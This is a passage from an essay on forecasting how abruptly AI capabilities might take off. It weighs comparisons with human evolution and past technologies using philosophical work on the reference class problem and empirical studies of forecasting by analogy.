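Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's argument well. If culture becomes useful only once other skills are good enough, usefulness itself has a threshold, and AI might have one too. Ngo cites research on copying errors. If each person copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, it survives about ten steps on average, and at 95% about twenty. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture accumulate much faster. Someone objected that this shows a sharp improvement in passing on one skill, not in the number of skills an animal can pass on, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Ngo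 conceded the argument wasn't conclusive.

On the claim about developers, Ngo points out that AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen culture would have predicted how much it could help chimpanzees. Even developers who know what they want may be unable to specify it. They may have to train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that the skills carry over, which would make them more like evolution than Christiano assumes.

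*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point about developers relying on substitute measures. It adds that evolution moves in small steps, so a rapid gain along the way suggests that some small changes to a mind's design improve it a lot. It concludes that human evolution is still weak evidence for a jump. A commenter replied that evolution may have started selecting for intelligence late and then made fast but smooth progress, in which case human evolution is little evidence either way.

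A reader of Ngo's post noted that Christiano seems to need both claims, which have a joint probability of only 15% if they are independent. The reader asked why Ngo had therefore moved only slightly towards expecting an abrupt takeoff. Ngo replied that by the fourth level of argument and counterargument, people are no longer confident that they are discussing the right thing, and have left out most of the relevant considerations.

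Readers disagreed about which view the claim about chimpanzees supported. Ngo had treated the existence of simple changes as support for Christiano, but some readers thought it supported a jump, because AI might also be a simple change away from far greater ability. Ngo then offered a clearer version, in which someone breeds monkeys by always selecting those that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect much smoother progress than in human evolution, and Ngo leaned slightly the other way. This version made their disagreement much more precise, but nobody can run the experiment to settle it.

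### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, looks for the cause in how knowledge passes between generations. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost and only its genes survive. Pope assumes that a brain makes at least two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Human culture preserved some of this learning. Pope calculates that even if it preserved only one part in ten thousand, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

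On this account, individual brains improved smoothly and the jump came from removing a bottleneck. Pope argues that AI development has no such bottleneck, because developers put most of their computing power into training one large model rather than running billions of learning steps in each of many small models, deleting them all, and slightly adjusting the design. He compares the evolution argument to worrying about exploding cars because one manufacturer used landmines as hubcaps. That firm's cars are no guide to how likely other manufacturers' cars are to explode.

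Pope's explanation lowers the limit on how much the comparison with evolution can raise a forecast. If there is a 50% chance that he or Christiano is right (again an invented figure), the human jump can at most double the odds. A forecaster who started at 5% could then go no higher than about 10%.

Pope doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. He thinks AI systems could speed up AI research, or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. But he wants forecasters to judge those possibilities using evidence about AI, and he expects the relative gains to be smaller than those humans got from culture.

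Critics of the cultural explanation point out that humans seem to have become general reasoners at about the same time as they began to accumulate culture, which would be an odd coincidence if only culture mattered. Individual scientists and inventors have also contributed far more than their share, which suggests that reasoning ability matters a lot. And chimpanzees learn important skills from one another without accumulating knowledge as humans do, so the ability to pass on some learning can't be the whole explanation.

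AI could also have a bottleneck of its own. If AI systems learn a lot while doing their tasks and then lose it, a method for keeping and sharing that knowledge could produce a lot of progress at once. Pope's conclusion therefore depends on how developers build AI at the time of takeoff. A forecaster can check this by asking how much AI systems learn outside their main training and how much of that knowledge reaches their successors.

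### When a shared feature supports a prediction

Counting the features two things share isn't enough to show that their resemblance supports a prediction. John Stuart Mill thought that if two familiar things agree in nine out of ten properties, there is a 90% chance that they share the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) objects that there is no fixed way to count properties, and that people who argue from an analogy choose which ones to list. Many shared properties may also be irrelevant. In 1785 Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons.

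In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. She wrote the features of the known case in one column and those of the new case in another. Similarities run across the columns. The important relations run down the first column, from the known case's features to its outcome, and Hesse required them to be causal. She also rejected an analogy if the new case was known to lack something essential to the known case.

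According to the encyclopedia, the causal requirement is too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the 12 properties and the attraction to points, but his argument was still good. Paul Bartha (2010) therefore requires only a clear connection of some kind between the shared features and the outcome in the known case. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

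Human brains and many AI systems are both networks of simple units that grew larger over time. By Hesse's and Bartha's standards, this similarity supports a prediction about AI only if network growth is connected to the jump from apes to humans. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is. Christiano and Pope each name another cause that they think AI lacks, which would be a critical difference. These standards don't settle who is right, but they require each side to explain the jump before concluding anything about AI.

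A shared feature can also make an outcome less likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some evidence for life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today, but it was probably a better place for life then because cold makes life less likely. Similarly, AI researchers may be able to take larger steps than evolution could, which makes AI less like evolution but could make a jump more likely.

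Bartha's conditions show whether an idea deserves investigation, but they don't give it a probability, so a forecaster who wants one needs a formula. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* also argues that Bartha doesn't explain how to combine his criteria, and that the criteria rely on vague words such as "relevant" and "critical".

### Turning similarity into weights

*Empirical Similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2006) proposes predicting an outcome by averaging past outcomes, with more weight on the cases most similar to the new one. Someone selling a house, for example, would look at recent sales and rely most on houses like hers. The prediction is Σ *sᵢyᵢ* / Σ *sᵢ*, where *yᵢ* is the outcome of past case *i* and *sᵢ* is its similarity to the new case.

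One way to measure similarity is *s* = exp(−Σ *wⱼdⱼ*²), where *dⱼ* is the difference on feature *j* and *wⱼ* is the importance of that feature. Two cases that match on every feature have a similarity of 1, and each difference reduces it. For yes-or-no features, *dⱼ* is 0 or 1, so the sum is the total importance of the features on which the cases differ.

The table applies this to takeoff. The answers are invented, and somebody could dispute any of them.

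| Feature | AI | Evolution | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody selects for usefulness | Yes | No | Yes |
| Somebody can plan ahead | Yes | No | Yes |
| Learning passes directly to the next generation | Yes | No | Yes |
| A search process settles most details of the design | Yes | Yes | No |
| One system handles many unrelated tasks | Yes | Yes | No |

AI differs from evolution on three features and from technology on two. If every feature has an importance of 1, AI's similarity to evolution is *e*⁻³, or about 0.050, and its similarity to technology is *e*⁻², or about 0.135. Evolution's share of the total similarity is 0.27. With the usual invented chances of a jump, 5% for technology and 60% for evolution, the forecast is about 20%.

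Now suppose the forecaster decides that the search process is three times as important as the other features. Although nothing about AI has changed, its similarity to technology falls to *e*⁻⁴, evolution's weight rises to 0.73, and the forecast rises to 45%.

The weights also depend on the exact form of the formula. The version used here is from *A similarity-based approach to prediction* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2011). In 2006 they took the square root of the weighted sum first, which would give evolution weights of 0.42 and 0.57 in the two calculations above. Even if every feature is equally important, the result depends on how large that importance is. Evolution's weight is 0.12 if every feature has an importance of 2, and 0.38 if every feature has an importance of one half.

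The formula also averages individual cases, so the decision to treat all of technology as one case affects the weights. If the forecaster entered AI Impacts' 38 trends separately, all with the same five answers, evolution's weight would fall from 0.27 to about 0.01.

A more basic limitation is that a weighted average always lies within the range of past outcomes. Gilboa and colleagues give the example of a quantity that has risen through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where their formula can't predict 6. They intend it for people who combine cases without forming a theory, and Christiano clearly has a theory. The formula can't put the chance of a jump below 5% or above 60%. But the chance could be below 5% if AI lacked whatever made humans jump and had even more of whatever makes technology smooth, and it could be above 60% if AI had several strong causes of a jump at once.

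### Choosing and weighting the features

Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which features to add. "Companies build it to sell" is true of AI and of many technologies but not of evolution, and adding it lowers evolution's weight from 0.27 to 0.12. "It develops abilities that nobody planned" could be true of AI and evolution but not of most technologies, and adding it instead raises evolution's weight to 0.5. The features in the table could have been chosen this way too. Hesse's and Bartha's conditions help a little, because anyone who proposes a feature has to explain how it is connected to jumps. Agreeing on the list before anyone fills in the answers would also help.

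Even when everybody is honest, overlapping features create the same grouping problem as overlapping classes. Christiano mentions evolution's lack of foresight to explain why it didn't select for abilities that would be useful later. The first two rows of the table may therefore describe a single difference. If the forecaster merges them, AI differs from each class on two features, evolution's weight rises from 0.27 to 0.5, and the forecast rises from 20% to 32.5%.

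Some features matter only in combination. Ngo suggests that new ideas and computing power may work this way in AI. If researchers overlook a powerful idea while computing power keeps growing, the idea may produce a big jump when someone finds it. An idea found early may bring only a small gain, and computing power alone may bring steady progress. The similarity formula can't represent this with only two classes, because it gives each feature its own importance and adds up the differences. It would work better with a large collection of past cases, since the most similar ones would share the whole combination.

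A large collection would also help in estimating the importance weights. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) describes how people could learn them from experience. Children may judge a car by its colour, but adults have learned that the make predicts quality much better. In the paper's model, as in stacking, a person predicts each past case from the others and looks for the importance weights that make the errors smallest.

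People who use this method should end up making the same predictions if they have many cases and few features. But several sets of weights usually fit the data equally well when there are few cases and many features. Argenziano and Gilboa contrast car theft, for which insurers have huge numbers of similar cases, with revolutions, for which historians have few cases and can always suggest another relevant feature. They think experts with the same information can reasonably disagree about revolutions.

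This problem is much worse for takeoff than for revolutions. With only one evolution case and one technology case, the forecaster can't use this method to learn anything about the importance weights. If the forecaster leaves out evolution, only technology remains, so the formula predicts technology's outcome whatever the weights are. Likewise, if the forecaster leaves out technology, the formula predicts evolution's outcome.

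Splitting technology into 38 trends helps show how much a feature matters if technologies differ on it. It can't show the importance of features they all share, such as having people who select for usefulness. The only contrast for those features is evolution, which differs from technology on all five features in the table. Any of the five could explain why there was a jump with apes but not with most technologies.

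More cases from evolution wouldn't solve this. Ngo mentions the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when many kinds of animal appeared in a fairly short time, as other possible leaps, but nobody was selecting for usefulness or planning ahead then either. Selective breeding might be more informative, because breeders choose the traits they want and can plan ahead, while their animals still inherit genes and not what earlier generations learned. If the traits breeders chose usually improved smoothly, while natural selection often produced jumps, Christiano's explanation would gain some support.

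Feature-by-feature matching does better on the evidence test. Christiano's argument would be weaker if developers often overlooked simple improvements that later produced sudden gains, and Pope's would be weaker if AI systems came to lose most of what they learn. Either of these conditions can change before takeoff, and a forecaster can say in advance which way each change would move the forecast.

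### Whether a causal account replaces the classes

If a forecaster knew exactly which features cause jumps, comparing AI with apes or ships might seem pointless. Aristotle gives the example of an Athenian who argues against fighting neighbouring Thebes because the Thebans suffered from their war with their own neighbour, Phocis. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an Athenian who already knows that wars between neighbours are bad doesn't need the example. Pope similarly argues that if we understand why humans jumped and know that AI lacks the mechanism, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI. Yudkowsky also prefers causes to reference classes, but he draws a very different conclusion about the cause.

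Past cases remain useful to someone who knows which features matter but not how they combine. A buyer may know that a used car's value depends on its make, age, mileage, condition and accident history without knowing how to calculate a price from them. The buyer can still estimate the price from the recent sale of a car that matches on all five. Forecasters of AI takeoff can't do the same, because no past case matches AI on every feature that might matter.

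Forecasters also can't be certain of any causal account. Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident that Pope is right, and would use the 5% from technology if he is right and the 60% from evolution if he is wrong. The forecast is then 16%. This is still a weighted average of the two classes' figures, with the probability that Pope is right as the weight on technology.

The calculation assumes that the 5% from the technology comparison is correct once we exclude evolution. Christiano treats smooth progress as the default, and this is the step Yudkowsky objects to most. The technology comparison needs the same scrutiny as the evolution comparison. Ngo doubts that AI is much like earlier technologies, because a training process settles most of the details of a modern AI system while people contribute mainly high-level ideas. The computing power AI depends on has also become exponentially cheaper.

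Ngo would therefore compare AI with fields that rely directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing, rather than with technology in general. A forecaster who follows this advice uses a causal argument to choose a narrower reference class, but still has to find out how often those fields jumped.

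## Whether any rule fixes the right class

Ngo's advice to compare AI with a narrower set of fields resembles a rule from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended in 1949 using the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. Forecasters would not need to mix classes if such a rule always picked out one. A rule that instead set the weight of each class would let them mix classes and then correct each other's mistakes.

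### Reichenbach's narrowest class

In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, the philosopher Paul Thorn explains Reichenbach's rule using a neighbour's dog, Flint. Someone who knows only that 5% of dogs have fleas can put the chance that Flint has them at 5%. If they also know that Flint is a dachshund and what percentage of dachshunds have fleas, they should use that percentage instead.

The rule of preferring narrower classes can prevent bad mistakes. At a club in Washington, a white woman handed the historian John Hope Franklin her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black, and few of its members were. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out that race was the wrong thing to go by, because all the attendants wore uniforms. She would have concluded that Franklin wasn't an attendant if she had used the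 narrower class of black men at the club who weren't in uniform.

Narrower classes have fewer members, though, and the narrowest class that includes Flint contains only him. Its flea rate is either 0% or 100%, and we can't tell which without examining him. Anyone can also invent a narrow class that gives the answer they want. For example, in the class made up of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve, hardly any dogs live to twelve. Thorn notes that earlier theories excluded such classes without properly explaining how to recognise them.

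For AI, the narrowest class with any data might be AI Impacts' two AI trends, neither of which showed a jump. Two trends are too few for reliable statistics, but Reichenbach's rule sets no minimum number, so one forecaster could use only those two while another uses all 38 technology trends.

The rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. In Thorn's example, 60% of small dogs and 40% of boarhounds live to twelve, and Flint is both. Reichenbach advised making no judgement until there were data on small boarhounds.

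### What two rates imply about their overlap

AI isn't a product of biological evolution, so a forecaster has to widen the evolution class to include it, for example to "minds that came out of a long process of trial and selection". AI then belongs to both classes, so the invented chances of a jump, 5% for technology and 60% for evolution, are rates for overlapping classes.

Suppose the technology class has 1,000 past cases, 50 of them with a jump, and the evolution class has 100, 60 of them with a jump. Ten cases belong to both classes. If all ten had a jump, so did 40 of the other technology cases and 50 of the other evolution cases. If none of the ten did, those counts are 50 and 60. The class rates are 5% and 60% either way, so the rate in the overlap could be anything from 0% to 100%.

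A larger overlap would narrow the possibilities. If it made up half of the technology class, at most 10% of its members could have jumped, because only 5% of the whole class did. With these two rates, the share of the overlap that jumped could be anything from 0% to 100% as long as the overlap is no more than 5% of the technology class and 40% of the evolution class. The only known member of the overlap is AI, and its takeoff hasn't happened, so forecasters can't follow Reichenbach's advice to collect more data.

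The rate in the overlap between classes can also lie outside the range of the class rates. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle by the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger about a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only ten of whom paid. Ten of the spectators are former boy scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout, so the chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class.

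The puzzle's figures imply that Alfred paid, although the puzzle is supposed to have no answer. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be a Canadian scout, who can only be Alfred. The probability that he paid is therefore 100%, which no weighted average of 1%, 90% and 67% can equal.

### Hájek's argument that the problem is everyone's

A natural reply is that the trouble comes from treating probabilities as rates, and that a forecaster who means only a degree of belief can ignore it. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations of probability have versions of the same problem:

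- On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which something happens, so it depends on how one divides up the cases.
- On the logical interpretation, it is how strongly some evidence supports a conclusion, so it changes with the evidence one includes.
- On the propensity interpretation, it is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and one event can be the result of many set-ups, depending on how one describes them.
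- On the subjective interpretation, it is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs ought to follow known rates or chances, the person still has to decide which ones.

Some versions of these interpretations avoid the reference class problem. A subjectivist can require only that a person's beliefs fit together, which makes 5%, 32.5% and 60% all acceptable probabilities of a jump. But Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting probabilities. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly concludes that calling a probability a credence (a degree of belief) doesn't settle which objective facts should constrain it.

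Different reference classes can give the same event different probabilities. Hájek argues that none of them is the one true probability, because every probability depends on a condition. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the probability of A given B as the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of B. Hájek takes conditional probability as basic instead. If somebody tosses a fair coin, the chance of heads is a half, even if nobody can say how likely a toss is. In the same way, a jump can have a 5% chance given that AI is a technology and a 60% chance given that AI came out of a long process of selection, without contradiction.

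Hájek concedes that the other question, which conditional probability to act on, remains. A forecaster who answers it with weights has to say what the weights are conditional on. To use invented figures, evolution might deserve a weight of 0.5 given how neural networks learn, but only 0.1 given the poor record of comparisons between machines and animals. Averaging the two weights would require another pair of weights, so at some point the forecaster has to use judgement to decide where to stop.

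A weighted average also requires conditions of which exactly one is true, but "AI is a technology" and "AI came out of a long process of selection" are both true. The weights therefore have to be probabilities of competing claims about how AI works, and a forecaster who has those probabilities no longer needs to ask which class AI belongs to.

Weights can still be useful when no rule determines them. *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* (2007), part of a dispute about probability in court, accepts that reference class problems are everywhere but denies that they rule out formal analysis. A witness can choose a class by judgement, and a judge can still use the resulting calculation to assess an inference. Likewise, a forecaster who publishes a weight of 0.1 gives critics a specific number to dispute.

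### Rules for combining conflicting classes

Several philosophers think Reichenbach gave up too early, and that two conflicting rates support a conclusion even when the rate in the overlap is unknown. Their methods give very different results when applied to the invented rates of 5% and 60%.

| Method | What it needs besides the two rates | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg and Teng's interval | Nothing | Between 5% and 60% |
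| Thorn's pairs | A limit on how often a class can be counted | 7% |
| Pollock's rule | The overall rate of jumps | 7% if that rate is 50%, 42% if it is 10% |
| Maximum entropy | A list of the possible outcomes | 9% or 6%, depending on the list |

Thorn's method, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, combines two classes by pairing their members. In a hypothetical example, 5 of 100 technologies jumped, and so did 60 of 100 cases of evolution. Pairing every technology with every case of evolution gives 10,000 pairs. Both members jumped in 300 of them, and neither did in 3,800. Thorn discards the other 5,900 because their members had different outcomes. AI paired with itself can't be one of those, since both members are AI and so have the same outcome. Of the 4,100 pairs that remain, 300 jumped, or about 7%. Thorn argues that this set of pairs is narrower than either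 original class, so Reichenbach's rule favours using it.

If the two rates are *r* and *s*, the result is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)). This is the same as starting from even odds and multiplying by the odds for each rate. Rates of 60% and 40% give 50%, which seems fair. Rates of 60% and 70% give 78%, because Thorn thinks two features that each make something likely should together make it even more likely.

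A referee for Thorn's paper noticed that one could also form triples. A triple that counts evolution twice raises the chance of a jump from 7% to about 11%, and one that counts technology twice lowers it to 0.4%. Thorn gets back to 7% by limiting the length of such lists. He says he knows of no direct and compelling argument for a limit, but he argues indirectly that without one, the same trick would defeat every inference from a class to its members, including the one about Flint's fleas.

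Thorn presents 7% as a reasonable belief for someone who knows nothing else relevant, not as the actual rate in the overlap. Any informative data about the overlap would take priority. Takeoff forecasters know much more, such as that AI developers select for usefulness and that AI systems might help design their successors. The formula can't take these facts into account, and forecasters disagree about what they imply.

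The philosopher John Pollock's rule also uses the overall rate of the outcome, *u*. It estimates the rate in the overlap as *rs*(1 − *u*) / (*u*(1 − *r* − *s*) + *rs*), which matches Thorn's formula when *u* is 50%. Thorn finds the results peculiar when *u* is very low. For example, if half the members of each class have some property, but only 1% of all objects do, Pollock's rule puts the rate in the overlap at about 99%.

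That result isn't always absurd. If two independent test results each raise a patient's chance of having a rare disease from 1% to 50%, together they raise it to 99%. Thorn's formula would leave the patient at 50%, because it treats a 50% rate as no evidence. Jumps are rare in most records, so a 60% rate could be stronger evidence than his formula allows. His other complaint about Pollock is harder to answer. Pollock's overall class contains every object, and nobody knows how often objects in general jump. A forecaster could use all known processes of improvement instead, but that means choosing another reference class.

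Henry Kyburg and Choh Man Teng are more cautious and would conclude only that the chance lies somewhere between the two rates. This avoids false precision, but the example of Alfred at the rodeo shows that the interval can miss the truth. The interval also gives a forecaster no more information about AI than the original disagreement did.

Objective Bayesians, who think evidence should determine degrees of belief as far as possible, often use maximum entropy. Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility, and it is higher when the probabilities are more even. The forecaster lists every combination of being a technology or not, being a product of selection or not, and jumping or not, then chooses the most even probabilities that still give technologies a 5% rate of jumps and products of selection a 60% rate. The chance of a jump for something in both classes is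 then about 9%. It falls to about 6% if the forecaster lists small and large jumps separately, so the method fails the grouping test much as averages do.

Evidence about mechanisms would help more than any of these formulas. Suppose a doctor knows the stroke rate among smokers and among people with high cholesterol, but not among smokers with high cholesterol. If smoking and cholesterol damage blood vessels in separate ways, the doctor can reasonably expect a higher risk from both than from either alone. If one does its damage mainly through the other, having both adds little risk. For takeoff, the corresponding evidence would show whether being engineered removes whatever caused the human jump, which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about.

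### Choosing a class by statistical test

Courts face the same problem when each side proposes its own class. Edward Cheng's *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (2009) gives the example of a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty with no family history of cancer, whose normal risk is low. The defendant points out that she smokes, which would place her in a class with a higher normal risk.

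Cheng treats a reference class as a statistical model. A very narrow class fits past cases well but predicts new ones badly because it also fits random noise, as a curve drawn through every data point does. A very broad class is too simple to capture the pattern, like a straight line through curved data. Statisticians balance fit against complexity with formulas such as the Akaike Information Criterion, 2*k* − 2 ln *L*, where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates, *L* is the probability it gives to the observed data, and a lower score is better.

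The criterion can be useful for technology. In AI Impacts' survey, 11 of the 16 product-feature trends had a large jump, and none of the six main-job trends did. A single rate for all 22 trends scores 32.5, while separate rates for the two kinds of trend score 23.9. The lower score clearly favours splitting the class, but a forecaster still has to decide which kind of trend AI capability is.

It is much less useful for choosing between technology and evolution. About 12 of AI Impacts' 38 trends contain a large, robust jump. If we count human evolution as one more case with a jump, a single rate for all 39 cases scores 51.6. Giving evolution its own rate scores 51.4, practically a tie, because with only one case of evolution, the better fit barely makes up for the extra complexity.

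Cheng claims to have solved the reference class problem only for courts. Nobody knows how to find the best possible model, but a court only has to decide which of the two sides' reference classes is better. The same comparison suits two forecasters playing reference class tennis, provided both classes contain enough past cases to test.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) thinks Cheng's method is workable but more complicated than necessary. He would first find which features correlate with the outcome, then use the class of cases that share all the relevant ones. In one trial, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled through JFK airport on seven earlier trips. It used the average amount found on other Nigerian smugglers caught there in the same period. Shonubi also collected tolls on the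 George Washington Bridge, but nobody had reason to think that affected how much heroin he carried.

Franklin's method needs enough cases that share all the relevant features. If there are none, he says the problem "is unsolved". His example is Jones, a Texan philosopher, in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. There are no data on Texan philosophers. Thorn's formula gives Jones a 50% chance of being a millionaire. Franklin thinks any combination of such different rates is unreliable even if it is correct, and that people may have to argue about whether being Texan or being a philosopher matters more to wealth. The same problem arises for AI, except that the two rates are also in dispute.

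### Many predictions and one takeoff

With enough cases, statistics can do much more. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that has two models for predicting which patients will soon be readmitted. Both match the actual readmission rate in every group anyone has checked, but they often disagree about individual patients. It might seem that the hospital has to pick one arbitrarily, but it can use the disagreement to improve them:

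1. Find the patients for whom the models' predictions differ by more than some small amount, and separate those for whom the first model's prediction is higher from those for whom it is lower.
2. Take a large enough one of these groups as a new reference class, and measure its actual readmission rate.
3. Correct any model whose average prediction for the group is too far from that rate.
4. Repeat until the models rarely disagree by much.

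Step 3 works because the two models' averages can't both be close to the actual rate. Suppose one model gives a group of patients a 5% chance of readmission and the other gives them 60%. If 20% of them return, the first model is off by 15 percentage points and the second by 40. Whatever the rate is, at least one model is off by 27.5 points or more. Each correction lowers the corrected model's average squared error, which can't go below zero, so the process has to end.

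Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would be enough for two fairly good models to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of cases. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so it is only a rough guide. By the same formula, about 120 cases would be enough for the models to agree to within 25 points on 75% of cases.

The procedure can't settle a prediction about a single case, because one case has no rate to compare with the two forecasts. Even takeoff wouldn't show whether the technology figure of 5% or the evolution figure of 60% was right. A jump would be 12 times as likely under the evolution figure, and a takeoff without one would be about 2.4 times as likely under the technology figure. Either result would be evidence for one figure without refuting the other, and it would come too late to help.

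A forecaster could try to treat takeoff as one of many predictions. Supporters of each comparison would write down a method for predicting jumps, apply it to hundreds of technologies and AI abilities, and correct the methods wherever they disagreed. This would be worth doing, and 120 cases may be within reach, since AI Impacts has already collected 38 trends. But Roth and Tolbert's guarantee assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same source as the ones to be predicted. Even if they are, with the looser target the two methods could still disagree sharply on a quarter of cases, and takeoff could be one of them. Treating takeoff as one more draw from a collection of past technologies also assumes that the technology class is the right one, which the evolution side denies.

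## How combined comparisons have performed as forecasts

Researchers have compared forecasts on many questions whose outcomes are now known. People who used several past cases usually forecast better than people who used one or none. But hardly any of these tests involved two comparisons that supported opposite forecasts, as comparisons with technology and evolution do for AI takeoff.

### Analogies for conflicts and policies

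People who forecast by analogy often use the first similar case that comes to mind. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a stricter procedure. Each expert lists similar past cases, rates how closely each resembles the new case, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the new one. An administrator then derives a forecast from the answers, for example by taking the outcome matched to the highest-rated case.

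In a test of the procedure on eight conflicts, experts predicted what the parties would decide. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance, while forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. This is a useful gain, but each forecast took the outcome of the most similar case, so the result supports thinking about several cases before choosing one, rather than averaging them.

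Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. This doesn't show that a second analogy improves a forecast, because experts weren't randomly assigned to this group. They were in it because they knew relevant cases, and some conflicts resemble many others while some resemble almost none. That difference between conflicts could explain the group's higher accuracy. As a hypothetical example, suppose that experts get 70% of familiar kinds of conflict right and 22% of strange ones, however many analogies they list. If half the forecasts concern each kind, overall accuracy is 46%. If four-fifths of the experts who can list two analogies are working on a familiar kind, that group's accuracy is about 60%.

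The experts in the 60% group might also be better forecasters. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* gives some reason to doubt this. In 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of eight conflicts, unaided experts did little better than novices, and the more experienced experts did no better than the rest. According to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28% accurate and 35 low-confidence ones were 41% accurate. The gap could easily be chance with so few forecasts, but giving confident experts more weight would not have helped.

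Later tests of analogies found smaller gains. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government policies, a laptop subsidy for students and an internet safety course for parents. One of the five questions was what percentage of eligible students would buy a laptop (87% did). Twenty experts worked unaided, and another 20 listed and rated analogies before making their forecasts. Analogies improved accuracy by only 8.4%. The experts recalled about one analogy per policy on average, so most had little to combine.

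Pooling people's knowledge seemed to help much more. Ten experts made anonymous forecasts, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own, which improved accuracy by 27% over unaided judgement. Another five met, shared their analogies and agreed on forecasts, which improved accuracy by 54.4% over the same baseline. But the five who met were a single group answering five questions, and all of them were highly expert, unlike the experts who worked unaided.

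Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, tried a similar comparison on business students. The students read a disguised description of a real space mission and predicted which of five ranges the share of its objectives achieved would fall into. Unaided, 22.64% chose the correct range, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The figure was 27.27% for students who used analogies and 57.14% for groups that pooled their analogies.

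These percentages are less precise than they look. They match 12 of 53 students, 12 of 44 students, and four of seven groups, although Litsiou and colleagues describe 45 students and eight groups. The students came from one class and did the three tasks in the same order within about a week. By the last task, they had more practice, more time and internet access, any of which could explain part of the improvement.

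In the 2007 experiment, collaboration did not help. *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies* (Savio, 2011) found that structured analogies beat unaided judgement in a series of experiments, but that the number of analogies an expert recalled did not seem to matter. Together, these studies support structured analogies over unaided judgement, but give much weaker support to the idea that two analogies are better than one.

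### When the list decides the answer

A structured method also can't correct for a biased list of cases. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to concern about global warming. They looked for earlier alarms about human damage to the environment, coded each one's features and outcome, and planned to forecast with a mechanical rule. The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the plan but not the execution. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he looked at the two of their 26 cases he knew something about, power lines and household radon.

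Green and Armstrong coded the alarms about power lines and radon as wrong in direction, as if the supposed hazards actually did good. Gelman thought the consensus was that power lines had no effect on cancer, which would call for a code of zero, and that radon does cause cancer. He also pointed out that both risks are bounded, while the feared effects of climate change are much larger. A reader noticed that none of the 26 alarms was coded as accurate. Any weighting of such a list leads to the conclusion that the new alarm is false too.

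Takeoff forecasters are even more exposed to this problem because they have two main comparisons and know in advance which answer each one supports. A mechanical rule can still give a biased result if the comparisons were chosen unfairly, so people on both sides would have to agree on the list of comparisons first.

### Larger and better reference classes

A larger class can help when its members are all of the same kind. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) found that a reference class of similar private-equity investments performed better than a few cases the decision maker already knew. In a second test, they forecast film revenue by combining a reference class with judgements of similarity, an approach related to Gilboa and colleagues' formula. This performed better than regression models.

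In an exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a private-equity team estimated the expected return on an investment from its own plan, and the median answer was about 50%. The team then compared the investment with similar ones and found that its forecast was more than double their average return. This suggests the team was too optimistic, but the investment was still under way, so the exercise couldn't show which figure was more accurate. In the same article, the head of a film studio said he usually compared a new film with one earlier film and had never used more than two.

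These results support looking at all 38 of AI Impacts' technology trends before drawing conclusions from guns or aeroplanes. They don't show how to combine technologies with apes, because the extra cases in the film test were also films. A larger sample of films reduces the effect of the odd flop or surprise hit.

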